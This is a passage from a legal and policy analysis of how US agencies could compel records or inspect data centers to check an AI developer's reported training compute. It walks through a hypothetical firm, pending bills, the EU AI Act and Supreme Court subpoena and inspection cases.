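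This makes section 6(b) the broadest current power over paper evidence of compute. In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The FTC could similarly order Northfield and its provider to report how many chips Northfield rented each day. The two companies have different interests, and each would risk prosecution for lying. But section 6(b) is mainly for studying an industry, and FTC staff took about a year to publish their report on the partnerships.

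The FTC normally investigates suspected violations of consumer protection law with a civil investigative demand, a kind of administrative subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

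The 2026 investigation shows that the FTC can demand internal safety records from a leading AI developer without a new law. That authority would not automatically extend to compute records. A false number sent to a government agency does not by itself deceive a consumer, so the FTC would need some link to customers, such as an advertisement in which Northfield claimed its model fell below the threshold. The FTC's statute also gives it access to a company's documents but not its server halls. To physically count the chips, the FTC would need Northfield's provider to let FTC staff in or another agency to help.

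### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois rely on public documents and reports more than on investigators. AEI describes the three states' AI laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the states' attorneys general have general investigative powers that predate those laws.

California's act allows the state attorney general to sue for civil penalties. A general statute on investigations by state departments also allows the attorney general to subpoena records and witnesses about suspected violations. If the attorney general suspected that Northfield had wrongly treated itself as exempt, they could probably subpoena the invoices.

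New York's act sets up an office for AI developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department examines banks on site, but that power comes from the banking laws and does not let the new office inspect data centers. The New York attorney general can issue subpoenas in cases of repeated fraud or illegality in business. Illinois adds a requirement that developers hire outside auditors, and its attorney general can demand records and testimony when investigating consumer fraud.

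A state may also have trouble enforcing a subpoena against a provider whose staff, records and buildings are outside the state. For example, Northfield could be based in California and rent its chips in Texas from a company headquartered in Washington State. A federal agency can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena wherever the recipient does business.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California announced proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out its existing act to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

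### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write regulations, receive reports and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the largest AI developers. As introduced, the bill gives the government access to audit reports but no power of its own to subpoena records or inspect premises.

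The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Under Secretary. The bill does not require a report specifically on compute, but the operation count determines whether a company has any of these duties. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

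This makes enforcement circular. If Northfield has no other large model and puts its newest one at 7.8 × 10^25, it can treat the act as irrelevant and will not hire an auditor or file anything. The audits might expose poor practice at companies that admit to being covered, but they cannot catch a company that wrongly leaves itself out, and the Under Secretary would have no subpoena power to find out.

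The Under Secretary could not use regulations to give the office a general right to see a cloud provider's records. Regulations could set the format and procedure for the act's reports, and could perhaps require a developer to explain how it counted operations. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it to cover a cluster of models just below that level.

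The government could get much more information through a lawsuit than the office could get on its own. The bill provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue for them. Federal civil procedure would then let each side demand documents, question witnesses and ask to inspect property, including property that belongs to outsiders such as Northfield's provider. But the government needs some evidence of a violation to bring the case, and it might never have enough if all it has is Northfield's own figure.

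The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. The department would depend on developers, auditors and informants for the facts it needs to decide whether to use this drastic power.

Rep. Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues reported that it makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. It still relies on IVOs. When Hashim and colleagues compared it with its two main rivals in December, they called it the least prescriptive and mentioned no new subpoena or inspection power.

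### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It relies on IVOs for the evaluations, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks in his September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

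Approval gives the government leverage that a subpoena does not. If an official can make approval depend on seeing Northfield's training logs, the company can refuse only by giving up the release. The government would not have to go to court, and delay would hurt the company instead of the agency. This works on a developer that applies. It has less force against a cloud provider, which has no model to release and may prefer to protect its customer. It also does nothing about a developer that keeps a model for internal use and never asks for approval, unless another part of the law covers internal use. (Whether a licensing system would also allow officials to enter without a warrant is a separate constitutional question.)

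The SAFE AI Act, which Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft on December 2, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, Hashim and colleagues report. The sponsors also promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and due process for the companies in their outline, Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer was still asking experts for changes to the text.

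An evaluator who works at Northfield every day has an advantage over an inspector who arrives six months after training ends. The evaluator could see a run while it was happening, hear engineers talk about its size, and notice if the company later changed its account. But testing a model is different from auditing chip-hours, and Northfield's chips are in someone else's building. Unless the final text gives evaluators a right to scheduler logs and cloud invoices, they may learn a lot about what the model can do without learning much about how many operations went into it.

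The draft's provisions on the pace of AI development could make compute records far more important. They would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing center, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input. Under current state laws, Northfield's operation count only determines whether other duties apply. If CAISI held the company to a limit of 10^26 operations, exceeding it would itself be a violation, and the agency would need a reliable way to count operations.

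Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not start work until the summer of 2028. Until then, the agencies would rely on their existing powers.

Neither the sponsors' statements nor Hashim and colleagues mention subpoenas, entry to data centers or a duty to keep training records in any of the three bills. A press release or short news article could easily omit such a clause, and all three texts may change. A record-keeping duty would be the easiest of these to add and perhaps the most valuable, since a subpoena cannot recover a log that the developer has already lawfully deleted.

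### Anthropic's draft and an earlier Senate bill

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained it in October 2026, and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes Politico's account. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

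The listed risks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If an evaluator discovered that Northfield had left 2 × 10^25 operations out of its total, the 72-hour duty would not apply, because that omission is not one of the listed risks.

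Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible policies that the company had been recommending since June. The two bills have a similar defect for checking compute, because each relies on private evaluators to tell the government what it needs to know.

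A 2025 Senate bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program at the Department of Energy, mandatory for developers whose systems crossed a compute threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and details of the training on request. Officials could then have obtained much of the evidence needed to recalculate a developer's compute total, but only for developers the program already covered.

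### The powers side by side

| Law or bill | Who could use it, and on whom | Purpose | Records and testimony | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | President or a delegate; any person | Administering the Act, including defense-industry studies | Both; can also require record-keeping | Yes |
| 2024 BIS proposal (never final) | BIS; developers and owners of large clusters | Assessing AI for national defense | Quarterly reports and follow-up questions | Only through section 705 |
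| Export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4820 | Commerce; people subject to export law | Enforcing export controls | Both | Can inspect controlled goods; no general power over premises |
| FTC Act | FTC; most businesses | Industry studies; unfair or deceptive practices | Both | No |
| California, New York and Illinois acts | State attorneys general, mostly under older laws; developers and some third parties | Suspected violations or fraud | Both, under the older laws | No power specific to AI |
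| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce; frontier developers | Managing catastrophic risk | Reports and audit findings; no subpoena | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce; frontier developers | Managing catastrophic risk | IVO assessments; no subpoena mentioned in public accounts | None mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce; developers seeking approval | Approving models before release | IVO assessments; no subpoena mentioned | None mentioned |
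| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce and CAISI; developers | Testing models, setting safety standards and limiting pace | Incident reports and government testing; no subpoena mentioned | Evaluators inside companies; no data-center entry mentioned |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, reporting to Commerce; developers | Finding imminent severe risks | Evaluators' reports; no subpoena mentioned | None mentioned |

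### The European Union's powers

The European Union has more complete powers to check a compute figure, though not to inspect the data center. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute used in training. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand that documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, with or without independent experts, and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission could ask Northfield directly how it arrived at 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well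 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and so within the range it supervises. However, both articles are aimed at the model's developer, so they do not cover a cloud provider that has not developed a model, and neither allows officials to enter a data center to count chips. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the stronger law for inspecting data centers and getting information from cloud providers, provided that it is still in force.

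## How does an agency compel logs and invoices, and what review must come first?

American agencies have far more power to demand documents than to enter buildings, so an agency that doubted Northfield's figure would almost certainly start with a subpoena. It could issue one without any evidence that Northfield had lied. Under an ordinary subpoena statute, the company would face no penalty for refusing until a court ordered it to comply. Courts developed most of these rules in disputes over payroll records, tax files and the salt trade.

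In this hypothetical, Congress has passed a compute-reporting law and given the Commerce Department an ordinary power to subpoena records and testimony under it. Northfield has reported 7.8 × 10^25 operations on 25,000 chips. Commerce has seen invoices for 40,000 chips and wants the scheduler logs, which should show how the other 15,000 were used.

### From the demand to contempt

Commerce first needs a statute that allows subpoenas on this subject, and it must follow any steps the statute requires. The statute can be old and little used. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), two companies objected that the FTC was using its power to demand reports in a way it never had before. The Supreme Court replied that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, although long disuse is a reason to look closely at whether the power exists. An agency that applied the Defense Production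 Act to AI training would rely on the same reasoning.

The agency then writes and serves the subpoena, which describes the records and sets a date and place for delivery. This takes little formality. For example, section 9 of the FTC Act lets a single commissioner sign a subpoena for documents from anywhere in the country. The Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984) quotes the provision.

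Lawyers for the two sides usually talk next. Commerce may have asked for more than it needs because it does not know how Northfield keeps its logs, and Northfield may have records that are easier to produce and contain the same information. If Northfield can document enough other work on the extra chips to rule out a total above 10^26, Commerce might accept those records and drop the rest of its request.

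Northfield would be unwise to skip this step. The companies in *Morton Salt* never asked the FTC to narrow or explain its order, so the Court declined to consider whether it was excessive. The Court said they should have gone to the FTC first with evidence of what compliance would cost.

If the talks fail, some statutes let the recipient petition the agency to revoke the subpoena. The Supreme Court's *McLane Co., Inc. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017) explains that employers can do this at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Northfield's petition would have a poor chance because it would ask Commerce to overrule itself, but it would put Northfield's objections on record.

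If Northfield still refuses, Commerce has to ask a federal district court for an order. The judge typically tells the company to explain why it should not comply, reads sworn statements from both sides and rules without a full trial. Northfield can appeal, but it must hand over the logs in the meantime unless a court pauses the order. If it defies the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complies.

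### Why a records subpoena needs no warrant

Under *Lone Steer*, officials can order a business to produce its records without the warrant that the Supreme Court requires for forced entry.

In January 1982 a Labor Department official telephoned the manager of Lone Steer, a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota. He said he would arrive the next morning to look at two years of payroll records, and she told him this was inconvenient. On February 2 he came with a colleague and waited in the lobby for 20 to 30 minutes. When the manager did not appear, he served a subpoena on another employee. The subpoena required someone familiar with the records to take them to the department's office in Bismarck, about 25 miles away.

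The district court refused to enforce the subpoena because the department had no warrant, relying on *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the 1978 decision on workplace-safety inspections. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. *Barlow's* and the similar cases before it concerned inspectors who wanted to enter nonpublic areas without consent. The officials at Lone Steer had gone no farther than a public lobby, and the subpoena did not authorize them to search anything. The motel could not insist on a warrant, but it could still challenge an unreasonable demand in court before it suffered any penalty.

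A Commerce official could therefore enter Northfield's reception area and serve a subpoena for every scheduler log from the 90-day run, but that subpoena would not allow the official to go further into the building and copy the logs from a server.

### What the judge checks

Once the dispute reaches a court, the judge will decide whether the agency may see the records and will mostly refuse to hear Northfield's arguments about whether it broke the law. Because of four Supreme Court decisions, courts nearly always grant the agency access.

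The earliest case is *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). A Labor Department official subpoenaed records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether they were breaking federal wage and hour law. The publishers called this a fishing expedition. They also argued that the law did not apply to them, and that a court had to settle that question before the department could see their records.

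The Court ruled against the publishers on both points. An agency does not need the probable cause that police need for a search warrant. It is enough that Congress authorized the investigation for a purpose it may pursue and that the documents are relevant to the investigation. The demand must also describe the documents adequately and ask for no more than the investigation requires. The department could use its subpoena to find out whether the wage law covered the publishers.

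This second ruling bears directly on Northfield, which argues that its model used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the law does not apply and Commerce has no right to see its logs. Under *Oklahoma Press*, Commerce would not have to prove that the model crossed the threshold before seeing the records that would show whether it did. The circular enforcement in the July text of the FRONTIER Act is therefore a drafting choice, and Congress could end it by adding a subpoena power that extends to determining whether a company is a frontier developer. If the power covered only "frontier developers," Northfield could still argue that it did not apply to the company.

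The department's evidence in *Oklahoma Press* was also thin. In its court papers, it alleged in general terms, on "information and belief", that each company published newspapers and did business across state lines. Commerce, by contrast, would have invoices that differ from Northfield's report by 15,000 chips.

*Morton Salt* reduced the test to three conditions: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The FTC wanted to make sure that the companies were obeying an earlier court decree, and the Supreme Court accepted that as a sufficient reason even though the agency had no evidence that they were disobeying it. The Court said that agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that companies are following the law, even if the request comes from nothing more than "official curiosity".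 It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or because it wants assurance that there was none. Commerce could therefore check a random sample of compute reports every year without suspecting any of the companies of a violation.

In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to look again at tax returns that it had already examined. The normal deadline for assessing more tax had passed, and only fraud would reopen those years. The company's president refused to produce the records unless the IRS explained why it suspected fraud. The Court did not require that explanation. It asked the IRS to show four things:

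1. The investigation has a legitimate purpose.
2. The material may be relevant to that purpose.
3. The IRS does not already have the information.
4. The IRS has followed the steps required by the tax code.

Powell concerned a tax summons, but lower courts have applied the same conditions to other agencies' subpoenas. Northfield might argue under the third condition that Commerce already has its compute report. That argument would probably fail, because the report gives only a total and the logs behind it contain different information.

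The taxpayer's main defense under *Powell* is to show that enforcement would abuse the court's process, as it would if an agency used a subpoena to harass a critic. If Northfield's chief executive had attacked the Commerce Secretary on television a week before the subpoena arrived, the company could argue that the subpoena was harassment. But it would need more evidence than the timing, and most of the evidence about motive would be in the agency's files.

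*McLane* shows how generously courts interpret relevance. Damiana Ochoa lost her job at McLane, a supply company, after she failed a physical test when she returned from maternity leave. The EEOC investigated whether the test discriminated against women and later also looked into possible age discrimination. McLane gave it an anonymous list of employees who had taken the test, with their sex, job and score, but withheld names and contact details. A district judge agreed with McLane that the withheld details could not show whether the test was discriminatory, but an appeals court reviewed the question afresh and disagreed.

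The Supreme Court ruled that appeals courts should normally defer to the district judge in such disputes, and it sent the case back. It also restated that if the charge is valid and the material relevant, the judge should enforce the subpoena unless the employer shows that it is too indefinite, has an illegitimate purpose or imposes an undue burden. "Relevant" covers virtually anything that might cast light on the allegations. Garden (2017), in *Court unanimously adopts abuse-of-discretion review for district court decisions*, observed that the Court repeatedly stressed how broad the EEOC's power was. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have ruled for the agency outright. Dinsmore's *Supreme Court Rules Decisions on EEOC Subpoenas Must Be Reviewed* recounts her view that the district judge had made a legal error by demanding more than relevance.

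Agencies usually win because most of these requirements are easy to show. Commerce can prove its authority by citing a statute and prove relevance with an invoice. Northfield has to prove that the demand is unreasonable, and it cannot use the hearing to contest whether its report was accurate. Appellate courts defer to the district judge's decision whether the agency wins or loses, so Commerce has a good reason to write a demand that no sensible district judge would reject.

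### *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*

Courts deciding subpoena cases have assumed that a business can object before it is punished. In *Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave businesses no such opportunity.

Los Angeles required hotel operators to record information about each guest and keep it on the premises for 90 days. Operators had to make the records available to "any officer of the Los Angeles Police Department for ...", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a fine, and the police could arrest them on the spot. The city said its officers needed to carry out spot checks. Motel owners complained that the checks came late at night and disrupted the families who ran the motels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court strikes down L.A. law allowing police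 to examine hotel registries* (2015).

A group of owners, including Naranjibhai and Ramilaben Patel, sued. The trial court and a panel of the federal appeals court ruled that police did not conduct a search when they read a register, because the owners had no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. A larger panel of the appeals court reversed, seven to four. It regarded the register as the hotel's private property, which the owner could stop others from reading.

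The Supreme Court agreed with the owners 5–4. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the opinion, and Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan joined it, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. A business facing an administrative search must have an opportunity for precompliance review by a neutral decision-maker, unless there is consent, an emergency or something similar. Los Angeles offered no such review, so the inspection provision was unconstitutional.

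Sotomayor explained how the city could fix it. An officer could serve an administrative subpoena at the front desk, without probable cause. An operator who objected could then move to quash the subpoena, or ask a decision-maker to cancel it, before any search. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, notes that an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the executive branch, would usually be enough. If the officer reasonably suspected that the operator might tamper with the register, the police could guard it until the hearing. The legal blog Inside Privacy adds that the Constitution requires only the opportunity for review, so no hearing is necessary when an operator hands over the register voluntarily.

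Los Angeles had also argued that nobody should be able to bring a facial challenge under the Fourth Amendment, because the reasonableness of a search always depends on its facts. A facial challenge attacks the law itself, while an as-applied challenge attacks one particular use of it. The Court rejected the city's position. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief on the point, welcomed the result because as-applied cases cost more and achieve less. *Inside Privacy* notes that a facial challenge is still unlikely to succeed if it is substantially unclear what conduct the law authorizes.

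Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought the ordinance was reasonable, noting that criminals had used cheap motels to imprison migrants and exploit children. He also argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The majority's narrow answer to that argument has consequences for AI well beyond record-keeping. In a separate dissent, which Thomas also joined, Justice Samuel Alito described five situations in which he believed the city could constitutionally enforce the ordinance. For example, an operator has no right to defy a warrant, so Alito saw no reason to strike down the provision for every case. The majority replied that other laws, such as the state's obstruction of justice law, could deal with some of those situations, and that this did not save the ordinance.

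Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision changed. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported that the city attorney, Mike Feuer, called it a "narrow ruling" that left most of the hotel-register law in place. Little expected that governments would have to re-examine many inspection programs. Both views are plausible, because the rule covers many programs but a legislature can satisfy it with a few lines of text.

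A standard subpoena statute for compute reports already satisfies *Patel*, because Northfield can take its objections to a judge before it suffers any penalty. A law that let Commerce officials demand a scheduler log on the spot and fine the company for refusing would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance. Under *Patel*, Northfield might be able to ask a court to strike down that law before being fined. Congress could still require developers to keep the logs, just as Los Angeles could still require hotels to keep registers.

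Daily penalties are a less obvious risk. Suppose Congress applied the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day to refusals of a records demand, counted from the first day, and gave Northfield no way to reach a judge until the government sued. A company with a reasonable objection could owe $180 million after 180 days, so few would risk refusing. The Court noticed this problem in *Morton Salt* but did not have to solve it, saying only that courts might not be powerless if the government let ruinous penalties build up while avoiding a judicial test. *Patel* strengthens the company's argument. A safer law would start the penalties only after a judge or administrative law judge had ruled.

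### Two demands for Northfield's logs

The outlines below are for the same investigation. Commerce could probably enforce the first as written, but the second has several faults, and Northfield could contest it on any of them.

| Part of the demand | Likely to survive | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To determine whether the named model took more than 10^26 operations to train | "To review the company's AI activities" |
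| Period | The 90 days of the declared run and 30 days on either side | Since the company's founding |
| Machines | The 40,000 chips on the invoices | Every computer the company has owned or rented |
| Records | For each job: start and end times, number of chips, submitting account and type of work; also the worksheet behind the reported total | "All documents and data relating to computing" |
| Exclusions | Model parameters, training data and customers' messages | None |
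| Delivery | A copy in the scheduler's usual format within 21 days | Originals of everything within 3 days |
| Objections | A named official to call; no penalty before a ruling | Daily penalties from the deadline, with no route to a judge |

The first demand is still broad. It covers every job on 40,000 chips, including experiments and customer services unrelated to the model. Those jobs become relevant once Northfield uses them to explain the extra 15,000 chips, though the company might call them irrelevant before then. The additional 30 days on either side would catch training that began before the declared start or continued after the declared end.

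The second demand would fail mostly because it is too broad. A judge could not tell which documents about "computing" bear on the count, and at an AI company nearly every document relates to computing in some way. In *Morton Salt* the Supreme Court warned that an investigation may be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power.

Even so, a judge might narrow the second demand to something like the first instead of rejecting it entirely. Commerce would then get roughly what it should have asked for, but several months late, and Northfield would have had a defensible reason to produce nothing in the meantime.

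### The objections a developer would raise

**Trade secrets.** A scheduler log can reveal valuable information about a company's research, such as that Northfield ran 400 small experiments on one technique and then moved 10,000 chips to it. Northfield can cite this risk to ask for conditions on how Commerce handles the log, but it is a weak reason for withholding the log. The Court wrote in *Morton Salt* that companies have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret". Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from public requests. Northfield could also replace the job names with codes and let officials consult the key at its office. Commerce would need some access to the key because a company can hide training under a misleading job name.

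**Security of model weights.** The weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. Northfield could reasonably argue that they would be less secure on a government file server than on its own. This concern doesn't affect most of the dispute, since invoices and job records contain no weights. It does apply to checkpoints, which contain the weights and which an examiner needs to re-run part of the training.

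In *Morton Salt*, one of the companies had a similar worry that, if it lost, the FTC could demand "reports" from carmakers that included actual cars. The Court answered that the FTC's power stopped well short of that. Northfield could argue that handing over its weights would be like a carmaker handing over its cars. The comparison is imperfect, because the FTC had demanded reports and a subpoena can cover existing computer files. Commerce would do better to avoid the argument by asking for digital fingerprints of the checkpoints and, if the statute or an agreement allowed it, having an examiner work with the checkpoints themselves on Northfield's machines.

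**Burden.** The burden depends heavily on which records Commerce wants. If it asked for one measurement from every chip every second, a 90-day run on 40,000 chips would produce about 311 billion readings, or some 2.5 terabytes at eight bytes each. Hourly averages would reduce that to 86.4 million readings, one for each chip-hour on the invoices. A scheduler log is normally smaller still, because it lists each job once. Northfield should bring figures like these to the negotiation, since few judges are persuaded by a bare claim of hardship. The companies in *Morton Salt* complained about cost only in their briefs, and the Court remarked that it had nothing but their assertions. A judge is also unlikely to believe that a company renting chips worth billions of dollars cannot afford to export a log.

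**Legal privilege.** If Northfield's lawyers advised it on whether to count repeated calculations or reinforcement learning, the company can generally withhold that advice. It cannot withhold the underlying operation counts by sending them to a lawyer, and it would have difficulty claiming that a worksheet engineers prepared for the compute report is legal advice.

**Self-incrimination.** The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be made to testify against themselves in a criminal case. Northfield can't use this privilege to withhold its records, even though a knowingly false report to a federal agency is a crime, because only human beings have the privilege. The Court reasoned in *Morton Salt* that the law lets a corporation act as an artificial person, and in return the government can demand disclosures that an individual could refuse. Under *Oklahoma Press*, a company's officers can't use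 the privilege to withhold corporate records either. Northfield's finance chief would have to hand over the company's invoices even if they showed that the finance chief had signed a false report.

The engineer who calculated the figure of 7.8 × 10^25 could refuse to answer questions about it if the answers might be self-incriminating. Commerce would then have to go without the testimony or ask the Justice Department to support an immunity order, which compels the engineer to answer but prevents prosecutors from using the answers. A prosecutor who hoped to charge the engineer would dislike such an order. Records don't raise this problem, so an agency has good reason to get the logs before it interviews anyone.

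The First Amendment protects free association, including people's right to join together for political or religious purposes, and a government demand for names can discourage them from doing so. The Supreme Court's most recent decision on subpoenas is based on this right and has made some challenges easier to bring.

In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. The subpoena sought 28 categories of documents, some of which would have revealed the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors who had given other than through one particular webpage. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) notes that the state had received no public complaints about the group. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower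 courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the group had not yet been injured because no state court had ordered it to produce anything.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on April 29, 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the injury began when the state made the demand and lasted until the demand was no longer outstanding. He rejected the attorney general's argument that the subpoena had no force until a state court enforced it, because donors would reasonably fear exposure in the meantime and the group might tone down its advocacy. The Court also rejected the argument that donors could still use one webpage anonymously, saying that the state may not push a group's supporters into a channel the state chose. The possibility that a state court would keep the names from the public did not help the attorney general either, because donors might fear the officials themselves.

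The ruling gave First Choice standing, the right to have a federal court hear its claim. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the Court did not decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment. The case went back to the appeals court.

Northfield would gain little from *First Choice* if Commerce asked only for scheduler logs, because a list of jobs and chip counts does not reveal anyone's politics. Its argument would be much stronger if Commerce also demanded records of the company's donations to a lobbying group, or the names of employees who had signed a public letter on AI policy. An agency counting operations needs neither, and would avoid the dispute by leaving them out. First Choice sued under a statute that covers state officials, so the decision is most directly useful against a state attorney general.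 King & Spalding expects companies to use the decision as leverage in negotiations, and regulators to respond by explaining more precisely why they need sensitive information.

A broader First Amendment claim would be that training a model is expression, so the government has no right to inspect it. The newspaper publishers made a similar argument in *Oklahoma Press*, and the Supreme Court answered that wage laws applied to newspapers as they did to other businesses. Northfield could distinguish the case because a compute law would apply only to AI developers. But the law would single them out by how many operations they performed, regardless of what their models output.

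### Delay and missing logs

Northfield would probably lose on most of these objections, but a company that wants time can draw out the litigation. Lone Steer received its subpoena in February 1982, and the Supreme Court ruled in January 1984. In *McLane*, a district judge first refused to enforce the EEOC's demand in April 2012, and five years later the Supreme Court sent the case back for further review. These examples are extreme, since most companies settle or comply much sooner. But even a six-month delay could give the company time to release the model and begin training its successor.

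Congress could shorten the process by setting deadlines for the district court and requiring companies to produce undisputed records while they argue about the others. Northfield might object to disclosing its job names, for example, but it would have no reason to withhold the start times and chip counts, which might be enough to resolve the matter.

As soon as an agency doubts a disclosure, it should send the company a preservation letter identifying the records to keep and telling it to suspend any automatic deletion. If Northfield's scheduler deletes its logs after 60 days, a subpoena that arrives three months after the run will be too late to obtain them. The letter may not be binding unless a statute backs it, but it makes later deletion very hard to explain as an accident. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the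 law can apply even before the investigation formally begins.

If Commerce has evidence that Northfield is about to delete the logs, it can ask a court to order the company to preserve them while the dispute continues. *Patel* let the police guard a hotel register for the same reason, but guarding a building does little to protect logs that an engineer can delete remotely. A digital fingerprint of the complete log, like those that developers could publish for their checkpoints, would work better. If Northfield sent one to Commerce on the day it received the subpoena, Commerce could check whether any log the company produced later had changed since that day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the jobs, but it also could not show whether the log was accurate to begin with. Northfield would still need a chance to object before any penalty for withholding the log.

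A compute law could also require developers to keep scheduler logs for several years, and presume that any rented chip-hours they cannot document were used for training, at a utilization set by regulation. At 40% utilization, if Northfield had no logs, its presumed total would be 1.24 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. The company would have a strong reason to keep its logs, because it could lower that total only by producing them.

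## When may inspectors enter a data center?

Inspectors may enter the closed parts of a data center if someone who controls them agrees or a judge has issued a warrant. An administrative warrant is fairly easy to get because the agency can show that it picked the building under a neutral plan, rather than that the company probably broke the law. But the agency also needs a statute that lets it inspect the premises, and apart from the Defense Production Act, no federal law clearly does that for AI data centers. This section therefore assumes that Congress has given Commerce the power to inspect any site that houses AI chips, alongside its subpoena power.

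### The right to refuse

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant named Camara was living at the back of the ground floor he leased. The inspector believed the building's permit did not allow this and asked to inspect the space. Camara refused because the inspector had no warrant. He refused again on two later visits, and the city charged him with a crime.

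In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that San Francisco could not punish Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. An occupant who is shown no warrant cannot tell whether the housing code calls for the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether anyone authorized it. Camara could challenge the inspection only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. A judge reviewing a warrant application can settle these points in advance without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the area.

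On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had refused entry to a fire inspector during a city-wide canvass and received a suspended $100 fine. Because a company can already contest a subpoena before it suffers any penalty, the Court saw no reason to give it less protection when an official seeks to enter its premises.

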